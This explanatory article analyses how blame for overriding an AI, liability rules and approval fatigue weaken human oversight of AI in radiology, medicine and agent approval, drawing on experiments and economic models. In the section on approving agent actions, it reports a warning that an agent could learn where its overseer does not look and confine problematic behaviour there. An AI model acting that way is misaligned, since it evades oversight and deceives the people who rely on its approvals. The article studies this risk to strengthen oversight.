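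The aid failed to mention six events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.4 of them, while students without it missed 0.2. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.9. They underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82 percent of the time when the actual figure was 94 percent. However, they were taking part for course credit, so mistakes probably had few consequences for them, and looking at the gauges distracted them from the joystick. The aid still helped overall, raising correct responses from 84 to 89 out of 100.

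Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) then tested whether people would make fewer of these errors if they had to answer for their performance. According to Wilkins's (2019) review of this research in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, they did, both when the aid failed to mention an event and when it gave a wrong instruction. An earlier paper by the same group, *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), found less automation bias among people who felt accountable for their accuracy or overall performance.

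*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, a 2017 experiment, gave 52 students a decision aid for a simulated combat task. The aid was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students made more errors with the less reliable aid, unless they were accountable for their performance.

Accountability has had a less clear effect on professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making airline pilots accountable in a simulator had no significant effect on their errors. Pilots who said they felt accountable made fewer errors, but this may be because conscientious pilots are more likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments. Pilots also already answer for their mistakes at work, so the experiment may have added little accountability. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*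 reports a hiring experiment in which reminding people that they were responsible for the final decision did not help, but telling them about the AI's error rates did.

The checking condition suggests that accountability for accuracy should encourage checking only if wrongly following the AI brings enough blame relative to wrongly overriding it. This accountability raises the blame for both errors. In the first example, if the two errors bring equal blame, a tenfold increase raises the benefit of checking from 0.35 to 3.5. If wrongly following brings only half as much blame as wrongly overriding, the same increase lowers the benefit from −0.05 to −0.5. Raising both penalties in proportion will not make the radiologist in that example check unless wrongly following brings at least 56 percent as much blame as wrongly overriding.

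Psychologists have found something similar in decisions made without machines. Wilkins cites a review by Lerner and Tetlock (1999), which concluded that accountability helps most when people learn about it before they decide and do not know what their audience thinks. A radiologist who expects a jury or manager to side with the AI already knows their view, so she can prepare a defence by agreeing with the AI instead of examining the scan.

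Holding people accountable for agreeing with an AI removes their reason to check it. If a care coordinator would lose her job for departing from a tool's forecast, as alleged at naviHealth, checking the forecast could only reveal errors she would be fired for correcting. The experiments above held people accountable for how well they performed, not for agreeing with the aid, so their results give no reason to expect careful checking in workplaces that set targets for agreement.

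More recent research suggests that the stakes and the effort of checking still affect how carefully people check current AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* found that all four studies in its sample that found no automation bias used experts doing tasks like those in their own work, while many of the studies that did find it used online workers who had no stake in the answer. Expertise could explain part of that difference, although it did not protect the radiologists who read mammograms with misleading suggestions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of AI agents said that how carefully they checked depended on the stakes, the time they had and their confidence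 in the AI.

Making checks easier does not always make them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display for reviewing the work of an AI that operates a computer. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. In the checking condition, the display reduced the effort of a check without clearly raising the chance of catching an error.

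An institution can also hold people accountable for whether they checked properly instead of whether they turned out to be right. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* models a reward that rises with the amount of checking, and finds that more workers then check the AI's output. The mock jurors similarly rewarded the radiologist who had read the scan twice, by blaming her only about as much as one who had no AI. If a documented check reduces the blame for a wrong override that much, the benefit of checking in the third row of the table rises from 0.13 to about 0.29, and the radiologist again chooses to check. But a hospital can usually see only that she recorded a second reading. A radiologist in a hurry could record one after a glance, much as some of the online workers chose to solve an image and then copied the AI.

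## Does the human remain an independent check on the AI?

When a radiologist signs off on an AI's reading, the hospital may count the scan as checked twice. The value of her check depends on how often she errs and whether she errs on the same scans as the AI. Blame for overriding the AI can change which scans she gets wrong, even if her total number of errors hardly changes.

### How two checks fail together

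Error correlation measures how closely errors in the final decisions match the AI's errors. It is zero if the errors are unrelated and one if they always occur in the same cases. An overseer is an independent check if she is as likely to be right when the AI is wrong as when the AI is right, which makes the error correlation zero.

Let e_A be the AI's error rate, e_H the human's, and ρ the error correlation. The share of cases in which both are wrong is

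e_A × e_H + ρ × √(e_A(1 − e_A) × e_H(1 − e_H))

If the AI's and the radiologist's errors were independent, both would fail on a share e_A × e_H of scans, and a positive correlation ρ between their errors raises that share. If each errs on 10 percent of scans, both fail on 1 percent of scans when ρ is 0, on 5.5 percent when it is 0.5, and on 10 percent when it is 1. The radiologist therefore misses 10, 55 or 100 percent of the AI's errors. The individual error rates are the same in all three cases, so a hospital that tested the AI and its radiologists separately could not tell how well the radiologists would catch the AI's mistakes.

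### AI errors that get past the overseer

In the earlier example with two random numbers, the overseer sees H, the AI sees M, and the case is bad when H + M is at least 1. The AI's errors on risky recommendations fill a triangle of area 1/8. With no penalty, the errors the overseer misses fill a triangle of area 1/32, a quarter of the AI's errors. The same holds for safe recommendations.

With an added loss of 2 for wrong overrides, the triangle of errors that get past her grows to an area of 9/128, or 56 percent of the AI's triangle. As the penalty increases, her triangle approaches the AI's, and in the limit every AI error gets through.

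The error correlation, ρ, can be calculated from the same areas. With no penalty, the AI is wrong in 25 percent of cases, the final decision in 12.5 percent, and both are wrong in 6.25 percent. Putting these numbers into the formula gives ρ = 0.22.

| Added loss for a wrong override | AI errors that get through | Error correlation | Final error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 25% | 0.22 | 12.5% |
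| 0.46 | 35% | 0.38 | 12.9% |
| 2 | 56% | 0.65 | 15.6% |
| 8 | 81% | 0.87 | 20.5% |
| Without limit | 100% | 1 | 25.0% |

An added loss of 0.46 reproduces the blame ratio implied by mock jurors' judgments of the missed brain bleed. It barely changes the final error rate, but the share of AI errors that get through rises from 25 to 35 percent. The overrides she gives up are close calls, so she avoids almost as many errors of her own as she lets through from the AI. A hospital that tracked only the total error rate would miss that more of the remaining errors were the AI's.

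In this example, the errors of an overseer who works alone have a correlation of −0.33 with the AI's errors. If H is below 1/2 and the case still turns out bad, M must be above 1/2, so the AI would have correctly recommended the safe action. The same reasoning applies in the opposite case, so she errs only where the AI is right. This result depends on the example's setup, in which H and M together determine the answer and cannot both point to the wrong one. In McLaughlin and Spiess's second example, where chance also affects the outcome, the correlation for an unaided overseer is −0.07.

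Real signals overlap more, because the radiologist and the AI look at the same picture, and a faint bleed is hard for both to see. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* compares an AI with radiologists' ordinary decisions in breast screening. The AI would have ruled out 223 women who had cancer. Radiologists missed 82 of those cancers, and they also missed 66 that the AI would have kept for human reading. The AI would therefore have missed more than half of the 148 cancers that radiologists missed. Deference to this AI cannot explain the overlap, because the radiologists made their decisions in standard care, without this AI.

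A low error correlation isn't valuable in itself. An overseer who uses the AI's advice well is wrong half as often as an unaided one, even though the advice raises her error correlation from −0.33 to 0.22. In the second example, someone who used both numbers perfectly and feared no blame would still have an error correlation of 0.46, because nobody can foresee the part that depends on chance. So a positive correlation doesn't prove over-deference. An overseer falls short when she lets through errors that her private information should have caught.

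### What wrong advice does to experts

Researchers usually study whether humans remain an independent check on an AI by giving experts deliberately wrong advice. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions and say whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. The first session had no AI, and in the others an invented AI missed four cancers and raised eight false alarms. The team analyzed results from five radiologists, excluding a sixth who saw through the deception. For the four cancers that the AI missed, the radiologists' miss rate was 2.7 percent when they worked alone and between 20.7 and 33 percent with the AI, depending on how they received its results.

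The mammography experiment described earlier, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), found larger effects but had no condition without AI, so its readers may have made some of their errors on the wrongly labelled scans anyway. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* gave breast-imaging residents correct or deliberately wrong estimates of cancer risk. Wrong estimates made them worse at choosing what to do next for the patient, and the drop was concentrated among residents early in their training.

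Ophthalmologists seem to have been harder to mislead. In *Influence of artificial intelligence on ophthalmologists’ judgments in glaucoma*, 45 ophthalmologists graded 120 photographs of the back of the eye, first alone and then, at least a week later, with an AI that was wrong on 30 percent of the photographs.

| Error rate | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-rays, cancers missed | 2.7% | Lower than with no AI | 20.7–33.0% |
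| Chest X-rays, false alarms | 51.4% | Lower than with no AI | 80.5–86.0% |
| Mammograms, inexperienced readers | – | 20.3% | 80.2% |
| Mammograms, very experienced readers | – | 17.7% | 54.5% |
| Breast imaging, residents' next step | – | 16.0% | 32.7% |
| Eye photographs, glaucoma | 51.6% | 36.1% | 52.1% |

The no-AI figures for the X-rays cover only the cases the AI later got wrong, while the figure for glaucoma covers all the photographs. The ophthalmologists were about as accurate with wrong advice as they had been overall without advice. That suggests the wrong advice did little harm, unless the photographs that received it happened to be easier.

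The mammography AI was also wrong on 30 percent of cases after the practice set, so the two experiments are comparable. Their averages imply an error correlation of about 0.56 for inexperienced mammogram readers, 0.37 for very experienced ones and 0.15 for the ophthalmologists. In the glaucoma task, people were wrong about half the time on their own, which leaves less room for advice to make them worse.

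How an AI presents its advice also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked alone and others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4, an older language model. When the model gave a single wrong diagnosis, radiologists gave the same wrong answer 25 to 31 percent of the time if it included little or no explanation, and 30 percent of the time if it included step-by-step reasoning. When the model listed five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, they matched a wrong first choice 63 to 80 percent of the time, although a list of alternatives might seem to encourage more thought. Some radiologists would have made the same mistakes alone, so these figures are upper limits on how often the advice misled them.

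Physicians who oversee an AI could in principle notice its errors by watching what happens to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and half barely sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

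| | AI label: highly sensitive | AI label: barely sensitive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drug works equally well for everyone: share treated | 89% | 56% |
| Drug works equally well for everyone: rated effectiveness (correct answer 50) | 69.5 | 51 |
| Drug is useless: share treated | 78% | 37% |
| Drug is useless: rated effectiveness (correct answer 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, 70 percent of treated patients recovered, compared with 20 percent of untreated ones, whether or not the AI had picked them out. The physicians still concluded that the drug worked better for the patients the AI had picked. In the second experiment, 70 percent recovered with or without the drug, but the physicians thought it worked both for the patients the AI had picked and for the others.

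Following the AI made its mistake harder to discover. In the first experiment, physicians left an average of only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show what happened without the drug. Vinas and colleagues included no group without AI labels, so some of the overrating may not be due to the AI. They also concede that deferring to a classification may be sensible when the disease and the drug are both unfamiliar. Deferring was less sensible after 60 patients, but a doctor who knows the disease would have more information to judge by.

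An AI can also keep influencing people's decisions after they stop using it. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) describe their earlier experiment, in which people sorted tissue samples with a biased AI and kept making its characteristic mistake after it was removed. In their new experiments, warning people that the AI could err reduced this effect, but people who had both the AI and a warning still made more errors than people who had worked alone. If radiologists pick up an AI's habits in the same way, even a reading they record before seeing its result may not be fully independent of it.

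Training and experience help people resist wrong AI advice to different degrees. In a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, summarised in NEJM Clinician, those who received flawed advice from ChatGPT still scored significantly lower than those who received sound advice. In research described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, experienced primary care physicians resisted wrong advice better than medical students. This fits the mammography results, where experience reduced the effect but did not remove it.

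### How much of the matching comes from blame

These experiments rarely vary blame. One exception is the chest X-ray study, in which Bernstein and colleagues told the radiologists in one session that the AI's results would be kept in the patient's file, and in another that they would be deleted. When the results were to be kept, the radiologists missed 33 percent of the cancers that the AI had missed, compared with 26.7 percent when the results were to be deleted. They also accepted more of the AI's false alarms, 86 percent compared with 80.5 percent.

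Only the difference in false alarms was statistically clear, and it was small. Five radiologists read eight such scans in each session, so 5.5 percentage points is about two readings out of 40. The radiologists knew that no patient could sue them. A permanent record might add a penalty for overriding the AI, give cover for following it, or both, and the experiment cannot separate these effects. Most of the rise in errors remained when the radiologists believed that nobody would keep the AI's result, so fear of the record explains at most a small part of why their errors matched the AI's in this study.

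The claim that blame leads people to repeat an AI's errors is therefore mostly an inference. Kentucky judges and tennis umpires changed their decisions in ways that fit a fear of blame. If blame makes a radiologist follow the AI when she would otherwise have correctly overridden it, she repeats its error. How often this happens in hospitals is unknown. Dratsch told RSNA, a society of radiologists, that feeling accountable for their decisions could make people less prone to automation bias, but his experiment did not test this.

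### Experts who do catch the AI's errors

Doctors are sometimes very good at rejecting bad AI advice. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a researcher playing the nurse. For each patient with sepsis, the physicians chose doses of two treatments, saw an AI's recommendation, and said whether they would stop it from taking effect automatically. They stopped 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations. Counting those who asked for a senior colleague's opinion, 92 percent would probably have prevented the harm. When the nurse argued for the unsafe dose, the physicians changed their minds only 5 percent of the time.

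The unsafe doses were extreme, the physicians had already committed to their own doses, and they knew that the AI had not yet been tested on live patients. These conditions made the errors easier to catch than a faint bleed in a routine scan. The physicians also stopped 29 percent of the safe recommendations. If only one recommendation in a hundred were unsafe, physicians with these stopping rates would stop about 35 safe ones for every unsafe one. That might be acceptable if stopping means asking a colleague, but less so if it delays treatment.

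Radiologists may be more sceptical of an AI than of each other. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists acted as second readers of mammograms that either an AI or another radiologist had marked first. Their odds of correcting a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI. Telling them who had done the first reading also led to more corrections.

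The kind of errors the AI made may partly explain this. The second readers dismissed 63 percent of its false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits, which experts recognise easily, but only 21 percent of those about harmless masses. Even these sceptical readers were far from independent. Across human and AI first readings together, they corrected 213 of 446 errors and changed 68 of 1,314 correct readings to wrong ones. These counts imply an error correlation of about 0.54 between the first reading and the final decision. Some of that correlation reflects images that are hard for anyone, and some may come from seeing the first reader's marks.

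### Many overseers with the same AI

A group of people usually makes better decisions than its members because their mistakes differ. If three doctors vote on a diagnosis and each is wrong in 10 percent of cases, independently of the others, the majority is wrong in only 2.8 percent. If all three instead follow an AI that errs in 5 percent of cases, each doctor's error rate halves, but the majority's rises to 5 percent because all three votes now come from a single source. McLaughlin and Spiess cite Fügener and colleagues (2021), who found that following an AI too closely can reduce the diversity of opinion in a group and make its decisions worse.

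If only individual accuracy mattered, each doctor in this example would be right to follow the AI. A hospital that rewarded individual accuracy would encourage all three to follow it, even without a penalty for overriding. A penalty gap makes the problem worse by removing the overrides that would have kept their votes different.

The same can happen to safeguards outside the hospital. A patient who asks for a second opinion may go to a hospital that uses the same AI and, in effect, get the first opinion again. If the AI fails on images from a new type of scanner, every hospital that follows it will miss the same kinds of cases, so a regulator who compared their results would not see any hospital stand out.

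### Agreement that looks like confirmation

Suppose a hospital judges its AI by how often the radiologists' signed reports agree with it, so that every override counts as an AI error. In the example with two random numbers, the AI is always wrong in 25 percent of cases. With no penalty, overseers also override it in 25 percent of cases. The hospital then gets the right error rate, but only because there happen to be as many wrong overrides as uncorrected AI errors. With an added loss of 2, overrides fall to 12.5 percent of cases, and the AI's error rate appears to be half its true value. If the penalty is large enough, overseers never override the AI, and it appears to make no errors.

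A court or manager who saw those figures might conclude that a radiologist had even less excuse for overriding such an accurate tool. The penalty for overriding could then grow because of agreement that the penalty itself had produced.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how much this can distort an evaluation. They asked 410 online workers to tag quotations from community conversations with themes such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people tagged each quotation, and a theme counted as correct if at least three of them chose it. Some workers saw tags suggested by a language model, which they could accept or reject.

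The researchers scored each model with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high when a model finds most of the correct tags and adds few wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the tags of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the tags of people who had seen its suggestions. The score of a second model, Llama, rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The models' answers were the same in both comparisons, so the scores rose only because the human tags used as the standard were different.

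Having several reviewers did not solve the problem. Without suggestions, all five people agreed on 8 percent of the tags that GPT-4 had proposed. When the interface highlighted those tags in advance, they agreed on 38 percent. This agreement came partly from showing everyone the same suggestions, although researchers normally treat agreement as a sign that tags are reliable. The suggestions also changed what someone might conclude from the data. People working without suggestions found 4 quotations in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while people who saw text suggestions found 19.

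These tasks were subjective, and the suggestions may have pointed out themes that people had overlooked, in which case the lower score understated the model's performance. Whether a brain is bleeding is less a matter of opinion, and hospitals can sometimes check the diagnosis against later scans or surgery. But in many cases, the signed report is the only answer on file.

That report may also become a training label for the next version of the AI. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an intensive care model that wrongly predicts that a patient is dying. The doctors move the patient to palliative care, the patient dies early, and the record appears to confirm the prediction. A model trained on this record will be more likely to repeat the mistake. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*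 (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) uses simulations to examine how clinicians' trust in a model affects the rise in false alarms that this feedback causes. It also reports that AUC, a common measure of accuracy based on how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, can hide the damage. The share of healthy patients the model flagged was a more reliable warning.

Developers can also learn directly from overrides by treating them as evidence of what doctors prefer. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes a method for this and describes how it can fail. A clinician who accepts 95 percent of recommendations without thinking provides almost no information, but a simple training method would treat each acceptance as an endorsement. The proposed method gives more weight to the most capable clinicians, which helps only if they do not share a bias. Fear of overriding could be such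 a bias, because capable doctors face the same courts as other doctors.

Labels can still be useful when experts sometimes defer to an AI. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), 18 clinicians labelled medical text with software suggestions and corrected many of the wrong ones, so the researchers did not expect the suggestions to introduce much bias. But the clinicians took less initiative in adding labels that the software had not suggested, which would have been the most useful for training the next model. The researchers note that developers can correct for label errors if they know the pattern. But to learn how often experts defer to an AI, developers need to know what the experts would have decided without it.

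### People who approve an AI agent's actions

AI agents carry out tasks with many steps, such as changing files or making payments, and often ask the user to approve a step before continuing. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this arrangement makes users less able to check the agent. The agent produces plans and logs faster than anyone can read them. As users approve one request after another, they stop paying attention and gradually lose practice at the work they are meant to judge.

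Mitchell and colleagues draw on decades of research about automation and on recent accounts from programmers. They have not measured how many harmful actions users approve, so their paper makes the problem plausible but doesn't show how large it is. They say little about blame, but an approval request seems to create something like a penalty gap. The user wants the task finished, and refusing a harmless step stalls it immediately, while approving a harmful one may have no consequences for her until much later. Like the forms that some institutions require for an override, this delay burdens every refusal, including the correct ones.

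Long tasks magnify the effect. Suppose an agent asks for approval 50 times and each step has a 1 percent chance of being a harmful mistake. If nobody checks, the chance of at least one harmful step is about 40 percent. An overseer who lets through a quarter of the mistakes, like the one who faces no penalty in the example, cuts this to about 12 percent. An overseer who lets through 56 percent of them cuts it only to about 24 percent.

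A company could not tell from a high approval rate which kind of overseer it had. If one step in a hundred is harmful, a perfect overseer approves 99 percent of requests and someone who never reads them approves 100 percent. Laws such as the EU's AI Act rely on human oversight to catch errors in high-risk systems, but Vicente and Matute point out that current legislation does not define adequate supervision. The correlation between the AI's errors and those of a person with the formal power to reject its requests could be anywhere from zero to one.

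Approvals can also shape the agent if developers treat them as a sign of success and train on them. Developers may then reward whatever gets a tired person to approve, such as a confident summary that is easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent could go further by predicting what its overseer is unlikely to inspect and confining problematic behaviour to those areas. The joint-failure formula shows why this would be damaging. An overseer who catches 90 percent of randomly placed errors could miss nearly all of them if they occurred only where she did not look. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility and do not test it.

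They also answer several objections. One is that users might adapt to agents as they did to search engines, but a search engine returns a page to read, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. Better logs and explanations would help, though a tired user may not read those either. Another objection is that future AI will be so well aligned that it won't need overseers. In their view, this assumes progress that nobody has yet demonstrated, and training on human approval cannot settle the question if the approvals are careless.

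### When shared errors matter little

Overseers may not need to be independent if the AI is much more accurate than they are. Suppose an AI errs in 1 percent of cases and a doctor working alone errs in 10 percent, and that their errors are independent. If she always follows the AI, her errors correlate perfectly with the AI's, but her error rate falls from 10 to 1 percent. That prevents 90 errors per 1,000 cases, while catching every remaining AI error would prevent only 10 more.

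She would also struggle to catch the AI's errors. The two would disagree in 10.8 percent of cases, and the AI would be right in 11 of every 12 disagreements. Her independent opinion would help only if she, or someone else, could tell when the AI was wrong. Almog's freelancers relied less on the AI when a recruiter could see how much they used it, and they became less accurate.

A 2024 trial suggests that doctors can do worse by ignoring an AI than by copying it. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians worked through difficult cases, and half of the physicians used a language model. Those with the model scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. If the physicians with the model had followed it more closely,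 their errors would have matched the model's more often, but their patients would probably have been better off.

However, the arithmetic treats all errors as equally harmful. A doctor who catches few of the AI's errors may still catch the worst ones, as the physicians in the simulated ward did when a dose was extreme. The arithmetic also assumes that the AI's error rate stays at 1 percent, but a faulty data feed or a new scanner could raise it without warning. The overseer's private information is most valuable when that happens, but she may not use it after years of being punished for wrong overrides.

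If the 1 percent figure is based on how often doctors disagree with the AI, it could mean that the AI is very accurate or that doctors have stopped overriding it. Patients' later outcomes can help distinguish these explanations, but not when following the AI determined the outcome, as it did for the patient sent to palliative care.

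## Rules and designs meant to even out the penalties

A lawmaker or a hospital can try to narrow the penalty gap by reducing the blame for wrong overrides, refusing to accept the AI's agreement as an excuse for a wrong decision, or changing which recommendations the overseer sees. Most of these also affect how carefully the overseer checks the AI's recommendations, and some affect how accurate the developer is willing to make the AI.

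### Dividing the damages between maker and user

The simplest way to close the gap is to make the user pay for all the harm she causes, whatever the AI advised. A radiologist would then owe the same for a missed bleed whether she had followed the AI, overridden it or worked alone, so the override penalty and cover would both be zero. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, find that full user liability is the best rule if users know how accurate the AI is.

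In one model, a manufacturer chooses how accurate to make an AI and what to charge for it. For example, the AI might predict whether a patient has cancer. If it predicts cancer, the doctor gives an intensive treatment unless she discovers that it would not help this patient, and she is more likely to discover this if she makes more effort. Treating someone who has no cancer causes harm. A doctor who must pay damages for all of that harm has the right incentive to make an effort. She will also pay more for an accurate AI because it reduces the damages she owes, so the manufacturer has a reason to build one even though he never compensates patients.

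This fails when the doctor has automation bias, which Obidzinski and Oytana model as overestimating the AI's accuracy. Suppose the AI is right 90 percent of the time, the treatment has a 50 percent chance of being useless for a given patient, and treating someone without cancer does 100 units of harm. When the AI predicts cancer, finding out for certain whether the treatment would help prevents 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5 units of harm on average. A doctor who thinks the AI is right 95 percent of the time values this at 2.5 units, so she puts too little effort into finding out.

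Moving half of the liability to the manufacturer cuts the value of the doctor's effort to 1.25, but it can still help in two ways. First, it can correct how much the manufacturer spends on improving the AI. He earns more by raising the accuracy that users perceive, which may rise faster or slower than the real accuracy, so he may otherwise spend too much or too little. Second, if sharing liability leads him to build a less accurate AI, the doctor may look more carefully. In this example, though, the error rate she perceives would have to double, from 5 to 10 percent, just to restore her original effort. Obidzinski and Oytana derive the condition under which sharing helps and concede that it depends on facts that vary between products and settings.

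Sharing liability would not narrow the penalty gap. The doctor in the model overrides only when she knows the treatment is useless, so she never overrides wrongly, and the manufacturer's share only reduces the damages she pays. The gap would grow if real manufacturers paid part of the damages when their AI was wrong but nothing when a doctor had rejected correct advice.

A negligence rule avoids some of this. A court sets a minimum accuracy, and the manufacturer pays if his AI falls short of it. Otherwise the user pays everything. The rule does better than sharing when the manufacturer would otherwise make the AI too inaccurate and the court can both choose the right minimum and tell whether he met it. Once he meets it, the user bears the whole loss, so she keeps her full incentive to check the AI, though she may still overestimate it. Obidzinski and Oytana doubt that courts often know enough.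 Manufacturers usually understand better than courts what improvements are feasible, a vague standard leaves manufacturers unsure what is required, and establishing what they invested is expensive. A minimum also doesn't stop manufacturers who overspend on accuracy because users overrate each improvement.

### When the expert also has a reputation to protect

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, model an expert who uses generative AI, which sometimes produces plausible falsehoods. Their model includes motives other than avoiding damages, since a doctor who owes none may still care about her patient and her reputation.

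These numbers come from an illustration in their paper. An expert can take a safe action, worth nothing, or a risky one, worth 4 to her. In 30 percent of cases, the risky action does 20 units of harm to someone else. The expert then also loses 4 in reputation or regret, whoever pays the damages. The AI reports whether the case is good or bad, but when it hallucinates, its answer is right only by chance. The expert can run a check that catches 80 percent of hallucinations but lowers her payoff by 0.2.

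Under one rule, the expert pays for all harm. Under the other, the developer pays if the expert followed the AI, but the expert pays if she took the risky action against its advice. She would also pay if she had used no AI, so the second rule, as in Hospital B, protects her when she follows the AI without adding a penalty for overriding it.

Suppose the AI hallucinates half the time and has just recommended the risky action. The chance of harm is 12.5 percent if she follows the recommendation without checking it, and 2.5 percent if she checks it and backs out when she finds a hallucination.

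| Who pays if she follows | Her payoff from following unchecked | Her payoff from checking first | Harmful outcomes per 1,000 such recommendations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert | 1.0 | 1.9 | 25 |
| Developer | 3.5 | 2.4 | 125 |

Only the expert who has to pay for harm therefore checks the AI. But if harm also caused her a reputational loss of more than about 13 units, whoever paid, she would be cautious even when protected from liability, sometimes excessively so. De Chiara and colleagues find that she may check an AI so unreliable that a fully liable expert would take the safe action without consulting it. She may also refuse to use a fairly good AI because she expects that she won't check it once protected, and she fears the consequences.

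In this model, cover has the advantage of giving the developer a reason to reduce hallucinations. The expert cannot see how much he has invested in this, so she will not pay extra for it, and a developer who owes no damages invests nothing. But if he owes damages, an expert who catches 80 percent of his AI's hallucinations removes 80 percent of his incentive to prevent them.

Which rule is better depends on how reliable the AI already is. With the numbers in the illustration, making the expert pay gives the better total result if the AI is free of hallucinations less than about 65 percent of the time before any new investment. Above that level, making the developer pay is better. Above about 89 percent, even a fully liable expert would stop checking, so protecting the expert from liability no longer reduces checking.

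In Obidzinski and Oytana's model, the manufacturer invests even when the user is liable, because the user can judge the product, though imperfectly. De Chiara and colleagues get the same result when they assume that everyone can observe the AI's accuracy. Publishing performance data would therefore weaken the argument for protecting users from liability.

Developers can also promise to protect users from legal claims. In 2023, Microsoft promised to protect paying customers if copyright holders sued them over material its AI generated. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can attract users and commit the company to avoiding infringements, because it will have to pay for them.

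### The American Medical Association's proposal

In November 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the United States, called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products they used as intended injure patients. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. If a hospital, insurer or technology vendor requires physicians to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organisation to be responsible for harmful errors.

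The AMA's reasons are largely that a physician may be unable to verify the information behind an AI's recommendation, or to decline to use the AI if her hospital requires it. The AI might make a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former AMA president, told TechNation that placing all the liability for an algorithm's output on the end user "seems misguided," since developers, vendors or buyers are often better placed to bear it. He also spoke of reducing barriers to adoption. In *For health AI to work, physicians and patients have to trust it*, the AMA objected to a federal rule under which physicians could face penalties for relying on algorithms that cause discriminatory harm.

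Contracts can shift liability away from developers. Bettelheim describes an Alabama wrongful-death case over software that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final decisions to doctors. An earlier AMA framework, which Bruce (2026) covers in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. It also targets indemnification clauses, the contract terms that determine who covers whose losses.

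The proposed shield could widen the penalty gap, depending on how it treats doctors who override the AI. Bettelheim reports that the protection applies when an AI product injures a patient. A radiologist who dismisses a correct flag would presumably remain liable, because the AI has injured nobody. The shield would then give more protection to doctors who follow the AI without reducing the penalty for overriding it.

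Mock jurors' verdicts in the missed-bleed case suggest how large this effect is. The table reworks the earlier example with two random numbers, using the blame those verdicts imply for a radiologist who cares only about losing in court.

| | Blame for following | Blame for overriding | Penalty gap | AI errors that get through | Final error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No shield | 50 | 73 | 23 | 35% | 12.9% |
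| Shield halves blame for following | 25 | 73 | 48 | 55% | 15.5% |
| Shield removes blame for following | 0 | 73 | 73 | 100% | 25.0% |
| Shield halves both | 25 | 36 | 11 | 35% | 12.9% |

Under a complete shield for following, anyone who thought only about lawsuits would always follow the AI's advice, but most doctors think about more than lawsuits. If a radiologist gave the patient's injury the same weight as 50 points of blame, about half of the AI's errors would go uncorrected under the complete shield, compared with 30 percent under no shield.

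Halving the blame for both following and overriding the AI halves the gap between the two penalties. It doesn't change a radiologist's choice between following and overriding, because that depends on the ratio of the penalties, but it does halve what she gains from checking. In the earlier example of a radiologist deciding whether to check, halving only the blame for following was enough to make her stop checking.

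A narrower shield could meet the AMA's main concerns with less damage. If a physician cannot verify the inputs and knows nothing that the AI does not, protecting her changes little because she has no private information to ignore. Some errors also leave her no decision to make, such as when an AI misjudges the urgency of a case she has not yet seen. The AMA's *Why health care AI can’t replace medicine’s human component* describes the association's older policy on fully autonomous AI, which similarly holds developers liable for system failures and misdiagnoses. That policy does not widen the penalty gap, because fully autonomous AI has no human overseer.

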